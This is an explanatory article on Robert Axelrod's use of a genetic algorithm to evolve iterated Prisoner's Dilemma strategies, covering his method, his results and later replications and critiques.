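# Robert Axelrod's use of a genetic algorithm to evolve Prisoner's Dilemma strategies

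## The question Axelrod asked and the method he borrowed

In 1987 Robert Axelrod, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, published an experiment that used a genetic algorithm to evolve strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard game for studying how cooperation can arise among self-interested parties. A genetic algorithm scores a population of coded solutions, selects the better ones to reproduce, and recombines and mutates their codes. Axelrod started from random strategies. Most runs ended in strategies much like Tit for Tat, the simple rule that had won his two earlier computer tournaments, but about a quarter ended in strategies that scored higher than Tit for Tat. The experiment first appeared as a chapter in a collection on genetic algorithms. *Evolving New Strategies*, the version now online, was adapted for his 1997 book, *The Complexity of Cooperation*.

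### The game

In the Prisoner's Dilemma each of two players chooses either to cooperate or to defect. Axelrod used these payoffs, shown for the player who chooses the row:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **I cooperate** | R = 3 (reward for mutual cooperation) | S = 0 (sucker's payoff) |
| **I defect** | T = 5 (temptation to defect) | P = 1 (punishment for mutual defection) |

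Defecting earns 5 points instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. A player therefore scores more by defecting whatever the other does, but if both defect, each gets 1 point when they could have had 3 by cooperating. Because 2R is larger than T + S (6 against 5), a pair also cannot do better than steady cooperation by taking turns exploiting each other.

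This reasoning holds for a single round. When the same two players meet many times, each choice can depend on what happened before, and defecting now may make the other player less likely to cooperate later. A strategy in the repeated game specifies what to play after every possible history. Tit for Tat, one of the shortest, cooperates first and then copies the other player's previous move.

In a ten-round match, two players who both use Tit for Tat earn 30 points each, and two who always defect earn 10 each. When Tit for Tat meets constant defection, it loses the first round and ties the other nine, finishing with 9 points to the defector's 14. Tit for Tat never outscores its opponent in a match. When it does well, it does so by collecting many 3s from players who cooperate with it. Suppose a fraction *p* of a large field plays Tit for Tat and everyone else always defects. Tit for Tat then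 averages 9 + 21*p* points a match and constant defection averages 10 + 4*p*, so Tit for Tat is ahead only when *p* exceeds 1/17, or about 6 percent. Below that, constant defection does better. No strategy is best regardless of which strategies it plays against.

### Two tournaments and a simulation

Axelrod wanted to know what would do well in a field more varied than this one, so he invited game theorists to send in programs. Fourteen did, from disciplines including economics, political science and mathematics, and he paired every entry with every other and with a program that chose at random. Some entries were intricate. One modeled its opponent as a Markov process (a random process whose next step depends only on its present state) and used Bayesian inference to pick the best long-run reply. Tit for Tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, was the simplest entry and had the highest average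 score.

Axelrod then circulated the results and called for a second round. It drew 62 entries from six countries, most of them from computer hobbyists and some from professors of evolutionary biology, physics and computer science. A random program also competed again. Rapoport resubmitted Tit for Tat, and it won again. The main lesson Axelrod drew from the two rounds was to be "nice", his word for never being the first to defect.

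In *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984) he put the second-round programs through what he called an ecological simulation. Each program's share of the population grew or shrank each generation according to its score against the current mix. In the ten-round example above, a population split evenly between Tit for Tat and constant defection gives them average scores of 19.5 and 12, so in the next generation their shares would be about 62 and 38 percent. A program that prospers by exploiting weak ones reduces their numbers, which lowers its own later scores. But the simulation could only change the proportions of the programs it started with, so it could never produce a strategy that nobody had submitted. A student paper, *The Genetic Algorithm, the Evolution of Cooperation, and "Niceness" in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, distinguishes this multiplying of hand-crafted strategies from evolving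 new ones from a random start.

### What the tournaments could not settle

Everyone who entered a strategy in the tournaments had some idea of what the others would submit. Axelrod wondered whether Tit for Tat owed its success to those expectations, or whether reciprocity would also succeed "without any preconceptions about the tendencies or even the responsiveness of others". The expectations could well have mattered, because entrants who expect responsive opponents will write programs that are worth cooperating with, and Tit for Tat does well among such programs. The second tournament did little to remove this problem and may have made it worse, since Axelrod had told its entrants that Tit for Tat won the first.

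A third tournament, which a number of people asked Axelrod to hold, would not have helped either, because new entrants would have brought their own, better-informed expectations. He needed strategies that did not depend on anyone's guesses. He could generate them at random, but a random strategy is unlikely to be much good, and there is little to learn from a contest among bad players. So he needed a way to improve random strategies based only on their scores. If reciprocity emerged from that process, it could not have come from anyone's prior beliefs.

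But they could still have been present in the opponents. Axelrod ran two experiments. In one, the evolving strategies played fixed opponents taken from his second tournament, and in the other they played only each other. The latter is the cleaner test on this point.

Axelrod borrowed his method from John Holland, a computer scientist who had developed a way of searching for solutions by imitating natural selection. Both belonged to a small research group at Michigan called BACH, after the initials of its original members, Arthur Burks, Axelrod, Michael Cohen and Holland. Cohen had kept urging Axelrod to learn about Holland's method. Axelrod was already familiar with computer simulation and evolution. He had simulated hypothetical life forms on a computer for a high school science project in 1960, and had spent a summer at the University of Chicago reading evolutionary biology, before an interest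 in preventing nuclear war led him to political science. Stephanie Forrest and Reiko Tanese helped him with the programming.

### How a genetic algorithm works

*An Introduction to Simulated Evolutionary Optimization* (Fogel, 1994) lists Holland, Fraser, Bremermann and Reed as researchers who proposed similar procedures, all now called genetic algorithms. The version Axelrod knew was Holland's.

In a Michigan dissertation on the control of gas pipelines, Goldberg (1983) considered why someone would use a genetic algorithm rather than another search method. Methods based on calculus climb a slope toward the nearest peak, but a strategy made up of separate choices between C and D has no slope to climb. Enumeration tries every possibility in turn, which becomes impractical when there are too many. Purely random search does no better than enumeration in the long run. A genetic algorithm also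 relies on chance, but it concentrates its trials on recombinations of candidates that have already done well.

The experimenter first encodes each candidate solution as a string of symbols, called a chromosome, in which each position is a gene. Axelrod's chromosomes had seventy letters, each C or D, which together determined what the strategy would play in every situation it could distinguish. The computer then fills the first population with random strings.

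It then decodes each string, tries it out, and gives it a score, known as its fitness. For a game strategy, this means playing matches and averaging the points. Only this step and the choice of code depend on the problem. The rest of the algorithm contains nothing about cooperation or reciprocity, and if the experimenter changes the opponents, different strings will count as fit.

The next step is selection, in which a string's chance of reproducing is usually proportional to its fitness. Fogel gives an example with four strings of five binary digits, where each string's fitness is the square of the number it codes. The string 11000 codes 24 and scores 576. The four scores add up to 1,170, so this string has a 49 percent chance of being chosen at each draw, while 01000, which codes 8 and scores 64, has a chance of about 5.5 percent. Weak strings can still reproduce, but they do so less often.

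The computer pairs the chosen strings and performs crossover, cutting both parents at the same random point and joining the front of each to the back of the other. Suppose 11000 is paired with another of Fogel's strings, 10011, which codes 19, and both are cut after the second digit. One child is 11011, which codes 27 and scores 729, more than either parent. The other is 10000, which codes 16 and scores less than either parent, so selection will tend to remove it.

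Axelrod illustrates the same operation with two extreme strategies. One parent has 70 C's and always cooperates, while the other has 70 D's and always defects. If the break falls after the third gene, one child has three C's followed by 67 D's, and the other has three D's followed by 67 C's. (The online text misprints the second child as three D's followed by 67 D's, which would make it identical to the second parent.) Each child cooperates in some situations and defects in others, which neither parent could do. Whether this is useful depends on the situations.

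Mutation then changes a few letters at random. Goldberg calls it an insurance policy. If every string in the population came to have a C in the same place, crossover could not bring the D back, but mutation could. Fogel gives a typical mutation rate of one gene in a thousand to one in a hundred, compared with a 60 to 95 percent chance that a pair of parents will undergo crossover.

The children form a new population, the computer scores them, and the cycle repeats until a good enough solution turns up or the computing time runs out.

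Crossover is the distinctive part of the method and the most disputed. Goldberg thought of substrings as "notions" and compared the process to a trade show where experts swap ideas, with the best-known experts in greatest demand. Holland argued more formally that a single trial carries information about many patterns at once, because a string's score is partial evidence about every other string that shares some of its letters. Crossover works best if a good fragment stays good in a new string. Fogel (1998) reviewed a neglected 1967 study that tested recombination in various settings and found it most useful where the effects of genes do not depend on one another. In a Prisoner's Dilemma strategy they plainly do, because whether it pays to answer a defection with a defection depends on the strategy's moves in later rounds, which other genes determine. It was therefore far from obvious in advance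 that crossover would suit Axelrod's problem.

Fogel points out that, with selection in proportion to fitness, the best string in the population can disappear in any generation, and that the algorithm is not guaranteed to find the best solution. This did not trouble Goldberg. He argued that people judge a businessman by whether he does better than his competitors with the time and resources he has, not by whether he has achieved perfection.

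### Was Axelrod the first?

In the 1997 book, Axelrod describes his paper as the first to apply the genetic algorithm to evolving strategies in "an interactive setting". In the chapter itself, he writes that other researchers had represented game strategies as finite automata (simple machines that switch among a fixed number of states), but that nobody had used the genetic algorithm in "game theoretic settings".

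The broader wording is inaccurate. Stephen Smith had described a system that used a genetic method to learn poker betting in a 1980 thesis. In a later conference paper, *Flexible Learning of Problem Solving Heuristics Through Adaptive Search*, Smith (1983) reported that it played about as well as an earlier learning system that had needed a good deal of built-in knowledge about poker. Poker seems to qualify as an interactive setting, because the value of a bet depends on how the other player responds.

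Cory Fujiki and John Dickinson also applied a genetic algorithm to the Prisoner's Dilemma. They presented *Using the Genetic Algorithm to Generate LISP Source Code to Solve the Prisoner's Dilemma* in July 1987, at the second international conference on genetic algorithms. Their algorithm evolved programs in the LISP programming language, while Axelrod's evolved fixed strings of letters. Axelrod dates the earliest work in his book to 1986, so his experiments may predate the conference, but that doesn't show when Fujiki and Dickinson did theirs.

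A narrower claim holds if "game theoretic" means games defined by a table of payoffs. Smith's poker player is then not a counterexample, and Axelrod's chapter and Fujiki and Dickinson's paper are among the earliest published uses of a genetic algorithm on the Prisoner's Dilemma.

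## Evolving strategies against eight tournament programs

### The seventy-gene code

In *The Evolution of Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Axelrod (1987) considered only deterministic strategies that base each move on the outcomes of the last three rounds, and he encoded each strategy as a chromosome of seventy letters. A round has four possible outcomes for a player, labeled by the payoff: R, T, S or P. There are therefore 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible three-round histories. Each history has its own gene, a C or a D, which gives the player's next move. For instance, the gene for PPP gives the move after three rounds of mutual defection.

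A game begins with no history, so six more genes encode three imagined earlier rounds, with one gene for each player's move in each round. The first move depends entirely on these imagined rounds. Each real round then replaces an imagined one, and from the fourth move onward the choice depends only on real rounds.

Tit for Tat is easy to write in this code. It has a C for every history that ends in R or T, where the other player has just cooperated, and a D for every history that ends in S or P. Mitchell (1995), in *Genetic Algorithms*, gives the example of a one-round memory, where the whole strategy is CDCD, for R, S, T and P in that order. With a three-round memory, the strategy is CDCD repeated sixteen times, if the histories are listed so that the latest round changes fastest. Tit for Tat cooperates on the first move only if the other player's last imagined move is a C.

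Seventy letters with two options each give 2<sup>70</sup> strings, or about 1.2 × 10<sup>21</sup>, which is too many to search exhaustively. Axelrod wrote that a computer checking 100 of them a second since the beginning of the universe would have covered less than 1 percent, though for a universe 13.8 billion years old the figure is about 4 percent. Each of his runs scored 1,000 strategies.

The task was easier than the size of the space suggests, because many strings play identically. A strategy's own moves rule out many histories. Tit for Tat always repeats the other player's previous move, so if the imagined rounds also fit that pattern, only 16 of the 64 histories can come up in its games. The other 48 genes can take any value. Roughly one string in 300,000 plays exactly as Tit for Tat does against every possible opponent, though a thousand random draws would still probably miss it.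 Axelrod noticed that some strings are equivalent and remarked that this need not make the search easier, but it clearly helps in finding Tit for Tat.

### The eight opponents

The evolving strategies did not play all 63 programs from the second tournament. Axelrod had found that a program's scores against just eight of them accounted for 98 percent of the variance in scores against the full field, so he used those eight as representatives of the rest. Tit for Tat was not one of them. Benilov (2006), in *The Application of the Genetic Algorithm to Game Theory*, a master's thesis that reconstructs the experiment, lists the eight and the weight that each one carried:

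| Program | Written by | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Revised State Transition | J. Pinckley | 0.1574 |
| Tit for Tat with Check for Random | J. Graaskamp and K. Katzen | 0.1506 |
| Discoverer | R. Adams | 0.1185 |
| Tranquilizer | C. Feathers | 0.0876 |
| Adjuster | S. Feld | 0.0579 |
| Slow-Never | R. Falk and J. Langsted | 0.0492 |
| Tester | D. Gladstein | 0.0487 |
| Fink | R. Hufford | 0.0463 |

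A strategy's fitness was 110.55 plus a weighted sum of its points against the eight opponents. Steady mutual cooperation over a 151-move game earns 453 points, so a strategy that cooperated fully with all eight would have a fitness of about 435. Axelrod reports a fitness of 428 for Tit for Tat. The economist Robert Marks, who revisited the experiment in 1989, got 427 for Tit for Tat, 399 for constant cooperation and 320 for constant defection, according to Benilov.

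Axelrod's 1980 report on the tournament had used five representatives. The eight include all five, some under other names, and add Adjuster, Slow-Never and Fink. The five already explained a reported 97.9 percent of the variance, so the other three added very little to the prediction. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, reran the tournament from the surviving programs and refitted the formula to the same five. It explained 95.7 percent of the variance, and they found that using more than five opponents improved the fit only slightly. The selected opponents therefore summarize well how the submitted programs did, but they may not work equally well for strategies that no one submitted.

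### How a run worked

Each run began with 20 random chromosomes and lasted 50 generations. In every generation, each strategy played one game against each of the eight representatives. Games lasted 151 moves, the average length in the second tournament, so each generation involved about 24,000 moves. The evolved strategies remembered only three rounds, so they could not count moves in order to defect on the last one.

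Axelrod allotted matings by comparing each strategy's score with those of the rest of its generation. A strategy with an average score got one mating, a strategy one standard deviation above the mean got two, and a strategy one standard deviation below got none. This kept selection strong even when scores were close. If he had made the chance of reproducing proportional to fitness, a strategy scoring 450 would have had only 5 percent more offspring than one scoring 428. His method also let moderately successful strategies reproduce. Giving nearly all the matings to the best strategies would have raised the next generation's expected score, but it would have reduced the variety that later generations depended on.

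In each generation, ten matings produced two offspring each, which kept the population at 20. Each chromosome underwent one crossover and half a mutation per generation on average, so about ten of the population's 1,400 letters changed at random. Axelrod repeated the procedure forty times under identical conditions to see how much the outcome varied by chance.

### Reciprocity in most runs

In most of the forty runs, the median strategy ended up about as successful as Tit for Tat and played much like it. Axelrod picks out five genes that came to hold the same letter in the vast majority of the evolved strategies:

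| Last three rounds | What happened | Next move | Axelrod's name for the habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRR | Both cooperated throughout | C | Don't rock the boat |
| RRS | The other player defected out of the blue | D | Be provocable |
| TSR | Each exploited the other once, then both cooperated | C | Accept an apology |
| SRR | The other player defected, then both cooperated twice | C | Forget |
| PPP | Both defected throughout | D | Accept a rut |

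Tit for Tat makes the same move in all five cases. These cases cover only five of the 64 genes, but they are informative because they distinguish the evolved strategies from one that holds a grudge for as long as its memory lasts. Such a strategy would share the first two habits and the last, but would defect after TSR and SRR, where the evolved strategies cooperated.

Axelrod also reports that 95 percent of the time, the evolved strategies made the same choice Tit for Tat would have made. If he was counting moves actually played, as the wording suggests, this is weaker evidence of similarity than it seems. Two players who cooperate from the start spend almost the entire game in the history RRR, where even a strategy that always cooperates agrees with Tit for Tat. The remaining 5 percent is seven or eight moves a game, enough for quite a different opening.

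Like Tit for Tat, most of the evolved strategies achieved almost complete mutual cooperation with seven of the eight representatives and did badly only against Adjuster, a program that varies its rate of defection to try to exploit the other player. If Adjuster accounts for the whole gap between Tit for Tat's score of 428 and the 435 for full cooperation, Tit for Tat earned about 330 points from it instead of 453.

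The evolving strategies therefore came to reciprocate without a programmer who believed in reciprocity. But seven of the eight opponents would cooperate almost throughout with a player who behaved like Tit for Tat, and their programmers had written them knowing that Tit for Tat had won the first tournament. Reciprocity scored well against these opponents, so the algorithm found it.

### The eleven runs that beat Tit for Tat

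In eleven of the forty runs, the median strategy did substantially better than Tit for Tat, which Axelrod defined as a fitness of at least 450. Full cooperation with everyone gives only about 435, so a strategy had to exploit at least one opponent to reach 450. Half the population had to meet this criterion, so a run that had produced only two or three exceptional strategies by the last generation would not count.

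The successful strategies were not "nice", because they always defected on the first move and sometimes on the second as well. They then chose their moves based on the other player's response. They went on to exploit one of the eight representatives, but with most of the others they "apologized", in Axelrod's word, and settled into mutual cooperation. Two of the others cooperated with them somewhat less than with Tit for Tat, but the gain from exploiting the one representative outweighed this loss.

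As a made-up example, suppose such a strategy, with three rounds of memory, defects on the first move and cooperates on the second. Tit for Tat cooperates and then retaliates, which produces T followed by S. If the strategy has a C for that history, both players cooperate on the third move, and the game reaches TSR, one of the five histories in the table above. If it has a C there as well, they cooperate to the end. The opening loses the strategy only one point, because T and S together bring 5 points and two rounds of cooperation would have brought 6. An opponent that does not retaliate produces T followed by R instead. A different gene covers that history, and if it holds a D, the strategy can start to exploit the opponent.

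By the sixth move, the strategy no longer remembers either opening round, so it can only distinguish between kinds of opponent by the recent pattern of play. If it has a D after TTT and a C after RRR, it will keep exploiting an opponent it is already exploiting and keep cooperating with one that cooperates.

According to Axelrod, such a strategy must tell one opponent from another purely by their behavior, adjust its play to exploit the one that is exploitable, and do both without getting into too much trouble with the others. None of the programs that people had submitted to the tournament did all three.

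Axelrod does not name the exploited opponent, but the weights rule out Fink, Tester and Slow-Never. A strategy that scored 755 points against one of them, the maximum in 151 moves, and received full cooperation from the other seven would still fall just short of 450. Adjuster would have had to cooperate in at least 130 rounds in which the strategy defected, which seems unlikely for a program designed to exploit others. That leaves the four programs with the largest weights.

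The extra points may overstate how well the winning strategies would do against the whole field. The weights come from a formula that predicts the scores of 63 human-written programs. Unlike those programs, the winning strategies evolved to score well on the formula itself. If a strategy exploits a flaw in Revised State Transition, for example, the formula counts the gain as though the programs that Revised State Transition represents shared the flaw, which they may not. Axelrod gives no scores for the evolved strategies against the whole field.

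Axelrod claimed only that the highest-scoring evolved strategies did better than Tit for Tat against fixed proportions of these eight opponents, and he thought they would probably not be very robust in other environments. In an ecological simulation like his earlier one, they would have reduced the numbers of the program they exploited and so removed the source of their own success. The algorithm had also found them only by testing many strategies over many generations against unchanging opponents, which no tournament entrant could do. He concluded that the algorithm is good at developing "highly specialized adaptations to specific environmental settings". Mitchell similarly calls Tit for Tat a generalist and the highest-scoring evolved strategies specialists.

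### Why most runs missed them

Axelrod had not expected evolution to do much better than Tit for Tat, and in 29 of the 40 runs it didn't. He attributes this to reciprocity being a local optimum, a solution that any small change makes worse even though a very different one would be better.

Suppose a mutation makes one member of a population that plays Tit for Tat defect on the first move and changes nothing else. Against a Tit for Tat opponent, the mutant defects, then cooperates just as the opponent retaliates, then retaliates in turn. The two alternate between T and S until the game ends, and the mutant scores 380 points instead of 453. If it also had a gene for cooperating after the opponent's retaliation, it would score 452. But that gene is of little use to a strategy that never defects first, so selection would not have favored it beforehand. Either both changes have to appear together,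 or the first has to survive long enough for the second to appear. A mutant with only the first change is unlikely to last, because it loses 73 points in each game against a reciprocating opponent while the rest of the population scores as well as Tit for Tat.

The imagined rounds made the trap harder to escape. Axelrod found that nearly all the strategies within a run came to share the same six letters for these rounds, usually quite early, though the letters differed between runs. The imagined rounds determine which genes a strategy consults in its first few moves. Once the population shares them, the other genes adapt to them, and changing them later disrupts those adaptations. If the imagined rounds are RRR, for example, the gene that decides the first move also keeps mutual cooperation going for the rest of the game. Changing that gene to D would make the strategy defect on the first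 move, but also after any three rounds of mutual cooperation. The only other way to defect first is to change the imagined rounds, and then the second and third moves may also depend on genes that have adapted to some other purpose.

The content of the imagined rounds was thus arbitrary, but it was useful for the whole population to share it. Other genes became fixed without being useful. Some histories rarely occurred, so it hardly mattered whether their genes held a C or a D. But when a whole population descended from a few successful ancestors, it also inherited their letters for these histories. Biologists call this hitch-hiking, because a gene with no effect spreads by sharing a chromosome with genes that do have one. In Tit for Tat, up to 48 genes are never used, so many could spread this way.

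Because of both effects, a gene shared by a whole population is not necessarily useful. Someone who examined a single run would find many shared genes and might conclude that each was useful. Repeating the run shows which ones come out differently. Axelrod also needed his forty runs to learn that reciprocity was only a local optimum. A biologist in the field may have only one gene pool to study, and would then have no way to discover this.

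### One parent or two

To test whether crossover helped, Axelrod did forty more runs in which each offspring had a single parent and differed from it only by mutation. Most of these populations also evolved strategies about as good as Tit for Tat, so the main result does not depend on crossover. But only five of these runs passed 450, compared with eleven of forty when offspring had two parents. Axelrod concluded that sexual reproduction "does indeed help the search process".

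The runs give only modest evidence that two parents are better than one. Axelrod used a one-tailed chi-squared test, which estimates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least this large in the expected direction. The statistic is 2.81 and the probability is about 0.047, just under the conventional limit of 0.05. Counting differences in either direction doubles the probability to about 0.09. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts better, gives about 0.08 even when one-tailed. If one more one-parent run had succeeded, Axelrod's own test would also have given a probability above 0.05. Two parents may well be better for this problem, particularly since escaping from reciprocity takes several changes at once, but eighty runs were too few to establish it.

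Axelrod also called the genetic algorithm a highly efficient way to search such a large space, but he did not compare it with other kinds of search method, such as scoring the same number of random strings, or hill climbing, which changes one letter at a time and keeps the change if the score improves. The one-parent runs come closest to such a comparison because they used only selection and mutation. They easily found strategies as good as Tit for Tat, which suggests that a simpler method might have done so too.

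The page for this experiment in Axelrod's online archive, *Chapter 1. Evolving New Strategies* (University of Michigan Center for the Study of Complex Systems, 1996), states that the source code of his genetic algorithm is not available there, so anyone who wants to check the results has to rebuild the experiment. The archive does include the opponents, in a program that runs all 63 rules from the second tournament, which Axelrod (1996) describes in *TourExec-Doc*.

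Benilov obtained the code for the eight representatives from Marks, translated it by hand from Fortran into Java, and repeated the forty two-parent runs. The median strategy did not do substantially better than Tit for Tat in any of them, though some of the best individual strategies came closer to Axelrod's results. However, the translated programs were probably faulty, and Benilov suspected mistakes in the translation. Constant defection scored 319 against them, almost exactly what Marks had found, but constant cooperation scored 348 instead of 399 and Tit for Tat 378 instead of 427. Since only the scores of cooperating strategies were wrong, some of the translated programs apparently defected in response to cooperation when the originals would not have. Benilov's forty runs are therefore weak evidence against Axelrod's eleven.

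## Evolving strategies against one another

In his second experiment, Axelrod had each strategy play the nineteen others in its own generation instead of the eight representative tournament programs. He kept the seventy-gene code, the population of twenty and reproduction by two parents. He made ten runs.

Computer scientists call this co-evolution. A strategy's score depended on which others were in the population, and the opponents changed every generation because higher-scoring strategies left more offspring. As in the ecological simulation, a strategy that did well by exploiting weak ones would soon have fewer of them to exploit.

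### Why cooperation fell and then recovered

Axelrod reports that the randomly generated populations at first became less cooperative, and their average scores fell. After about ten or twenty generations the trend reversed, and both cooperation and scores rose.

The fall came first because few random strategies respond to what the other player does. Against an opponent who cooperates half the time regardless, constant defection averages 3 points a round and constant cooperation 1.5. Over 151 moves the defector earns 453 points, the same as each player earns when both always cooperate. Defectors therefore multiplied and met one another more often, and two constant defectors earn only 151 points each in a match.

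By then there was little left to exploit, and a few reciprocators could do well. A single Tit for Tat player among nineteen constant defectors averages 150 points a match, against 151.2 for the defectors, so it gains nothing from its willingness to cooperate. Two of them among eighteen defectors average about 166, while the defectors still get about 151. Compared with mutual defection, each reciprocator loses one point against every defector, in the first round, and gains about 300 against the other reciprocator. Under Axelrod's rule for allotting matings, these two would score three standard deviations above the mean and get about four matings each, or eight of the twenty places as parents. The real populations were more mixed, but the example shows why the turn to cooperation could be quick once it began.

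### What the ten runs establish

Axelrod concluded that reciprocity's success did not depend on what the tournament entrants expected of one another. People had written the opponents in the first experiment, so this conclusion rests on the ten co-evolution runs, where both the initial strategies and their opponents were random. Those runs show, in one setting, that reciprocity can arise and spread without anyone expecting it.

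These runs are weak evidence, however. Axelrod plots the average score over fifty generations of one typical run, but he doesn't give final scores for the other runs or list the genes that became common. The 95 percent agreement with Tit for Tat comes from the other experiment. A rising average score shows that the players cooperated more, but many strategies could produce it. For example, any two nice strategies earn 453 points each when they play each other, regardless of how they would have responded to a defection.

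The setting also favored reciprocity for reasons unrelated to expectations. Matches were long, every player met every other, and players never made a move by mistake. Under different conditions, the same kind of experiment can end in defection. *Twenty Years on* (Hoffmann 2000) reviews simulations by John Nachbar in which games lasted two or six rounds and players could remember the whole game. These populations converged on mutual defection, because a player who knows which round is the last has no reason to cooperate in it, and the same reasoning then applies to the round before.

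Axelrod's runs of fifty generations were also short. *The Exploitation of Cooperation in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* repeats his design and reports that populations had nearly always converged by about 250 generations. Cooperation almost always became dominant, which supports Axelrod's account of the recovery.

### Longer runs and other kinds of strategy

Kristian Lindgren (1991) let strategies become more complicated. He started with the simplest ones, which respond only to the other player's last move: always cooperate, always defect, Tit for Tat and its opposite. Mutation could change a strategy's responses or lengthen its memory, and players occasionally made mistakes. According to García and van Veelen's *No strategy can win in the repeated prisoner's dilemma* (2018), memories could reach five moves and runs could last 90,000 generations, 1,800 times as long as Axelrod's.

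Lindgren's populations went through long stable periods that ended abruptly when new strategies invaded. In *Generic Behavior in the Lindgren Non-Spatial Model of Iterated Two Player Games*, Shannon found the same pattern across a wide range of settings. The pattern disappeared without adaptation, so random turnover alone does not explain it. A run of fifty generations could easily fall within a single stable period.

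The economist John Miller represented strategies as finite automata, which can count moves or change their behavior permanently after some event. Strategies with a three-round memory cannot do this in general. He circulated the work in 1989 and published it in 1996 as *The Coevolution of Automata in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*. Reciprocal cooperation evolved within a few generations. According to Hoffmann's summary, about 44 percent of the final behavioral traits involved answering cooperation with cooperation, and about 70 percent involved answering defection with defection. Only 3 percent were triggers, which set off a fixed course of play for the rest of the game.

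Tit for Tat would score 100 percent on both kinds of reciprocity, and an automaton with random responses would score about 50. Miller's populations therefore punished defection much more reliably than they rewarded cooperation, at least if one counts traits regardless of how often play reached them. When he made players misperceive 5 percent of moves, cooperation declined but defecting strategies did not take over. Fewer traits went unused, because mistakes led players into situations they would not otherwise have met.

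David Fogel (1993) also evolved automata, with at most eight states, but used an evolutionary algorithm of his own. He had populations of 100 and ran most of them for 200 generations and a few for 1,000. Changing the number of players made little difference, but cooperation evolved more readily when T, the temptation to defect, was smaller. This may be because a smaller T reduces the early advantage that defectors had in the first phase of Axelrod's runs, while two reciprocators earn as much together as before. Against an unresponsive opponent who cooperates half the time, defection earns 1.5 points a round more than cooperation when T is 5, but only 1 point more when T is 4.

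Whether a population moves toward cooperation or defection can also depend on the mutation rate, the replacement rate and memory. Iliopoulos, Hintze and Adami (2010) found this in *Critical Dynamics in the Evolution of Stochastic Strategies*, where they evolved strategies that cooperate with some probability.

In the student paper on "niceness", Evan Hourigan and David Eck (2004) tested whether evolved cooperators are nice, a question Axelrod's ten runs had left open. They evolved 100 twenty-state automata, each of which played 100 rounds against every other. Averaged over 100 trials, mutual cooperation fell during the first fifty generations, as in Axelrod's runs, and then rose to about 450,000 of 495,000 possible joint moves, or 91 percent.

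The share of nice automata, by contrast, swung between nearly none and nearly all in a single trial of 5,000 generations. This can happen even when cooperation is high, because one unprovoked defection in 100 rounds is enough to make a strategy not nice. Hourigan and Eck also measured how reliably the automata retaliated. When nearly all of them were nice, the population sometimes lost this ability through drift, because none were defecting and retaliation had no effect on scores.

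They then turned 15 percent of the population into constant defectors in every generation. Players who did not retaliate were now at a disadvantage, and in the trial they plot, niceness settled near its maximum of 85 percent after about 1,685 generations. In some other trials it never appeared. When they linked twelve such populations in a ring and allowed migration between neighbors, all twelve eventually became nice, the first at generation 80 and the last at generation 800. So cooperators needed a steady supply of defectors to remain able to resist them.

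### No strategy is evolutionarily stable

The drift that Hourigan and Eck observed is an instance of a general problem. In the same year as Axelrod's chapter, Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987) proved the result stated in the title of their paper, *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, and argued that it cast doubt on several of Axelrod's conclusions about reciprocity. A pure strategy is one that never chooses its moves at random.

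The theorem depends on what "stable" means. Axelrod called a strategy A collectively stable if no other strategy scores higher against A than A scores against itself. Tit for Tat meets this condition if the game is likely enough to continue. But a newcomer B may score the same against A as A does, and the definition doesn't cover what happens next. Under the stricter condition that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Stability Concepts in Evolutionary Games* attributes to Boyd and Lorberbaum, if B ties in this way, A must also score at least as well as B against every third strategy.

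Brembs (1996), in *Chaos, cheating and cooperation*, explains the argument with two relatives of Tit for Tat. Tit for Two Tats retaliates only after two defections in a row. Suspicious Tit for Tat defects first and then copies the other player. With Axelrod's payoffs and 151 moves, each row strategy gets these scores against the strategies in the columns:

| | Tit for Tat | Tit for Two Tats | Suspicious Tit for Tat |
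|---|---|---|---|
| **Tit for Tat** | 453 | 453 | 375 |
| **Tit for Two Tats** | 453 | 453 | 450 |
| **Suspicious Tit for Tat** | 380 | 455 | 151 |

In a population of Tit for Tat, a Tit for Two Tats player does exactly as well as everyone else. If mutation keeps producing a few Suspicious Tit for Tat players, Tit for Tat gets caught in alternating retaliation with them, while Tit for Two Tats overlooks their first defection and cooperates from then on. Tit for Two Tats scores 75 points more in each of these matches, so it spreads. Once it is common, Suspicious Tit for Tat can spread too, because it scores 455 against Tit for Two Tats, where the others get 453.

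The same reasoning applies to any pure strategy. When it plays against itself, some histories never occur. A mutant that differs only in those histories will tie with it, and a third strategy may produce those histories and reward the mutant. Boyd and Lorberbaum's proof requires the chance of another round to exceed the smaller of (T − R)/(T − P) and (P − S)/(R − S). With Axelrod's payoffs these are 1/2 and 1/3, so the proof applies whenever the chance of another round is more than one in three. In 1994, Lorberbaum extended the result to strategies that choose at random.

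Ties in score can also allow defectors to invade. Strategies that always cooperate score the same as Tit for Tat in a population where everyone cooperates, so their numbers can grow by chance. In 151-move games, a constant defector outscores both once unconditional cooperators make up about half the population. García and van Veelen call this an indirect invasion and show that a population of defectors can be invaded in the same way. Suspicious Tit for Tat ties with constant defection, and once it is common, a strategy that opens by cooperating twice can establish cooperation. Over a long enough time, the population should therefore alternate between cooperation and defection. Hoffmann found such swings in co-evolution runs of thousands of generations, and higher mutation rates made invasions by tied strategies easier.

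Axelrod's ten runs were too short to test for this. At half a mutation per seventy-letter chromosome in each generation, a particular letter mutates about once in 140 generations. If a letter has no effect, chance alone would replace it throughout a population at roughly the same rate. Three letters, those for RRS, RSS and SSS, would have to change for Tit for Tat to become fully exploitable after a period of cooperation. The runs had only thirty or forty generations left when cooperation began to recover.

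### Binmore's criticism

The game theorist Ken Binmore made several such objections in his 1998 review of *The Complexity of Cooperation*. Game theorists had known since the 1950s that the indefinitely repeated game has infinitely many equilibria, some cooperative and some not. An equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Binmore credited Axelrod with drawing attention to evolution as a way of choosing among equilibria, but he rejected Axelrod's claims for Tit for Tat and thought that his simulations had "only rhetorical value".

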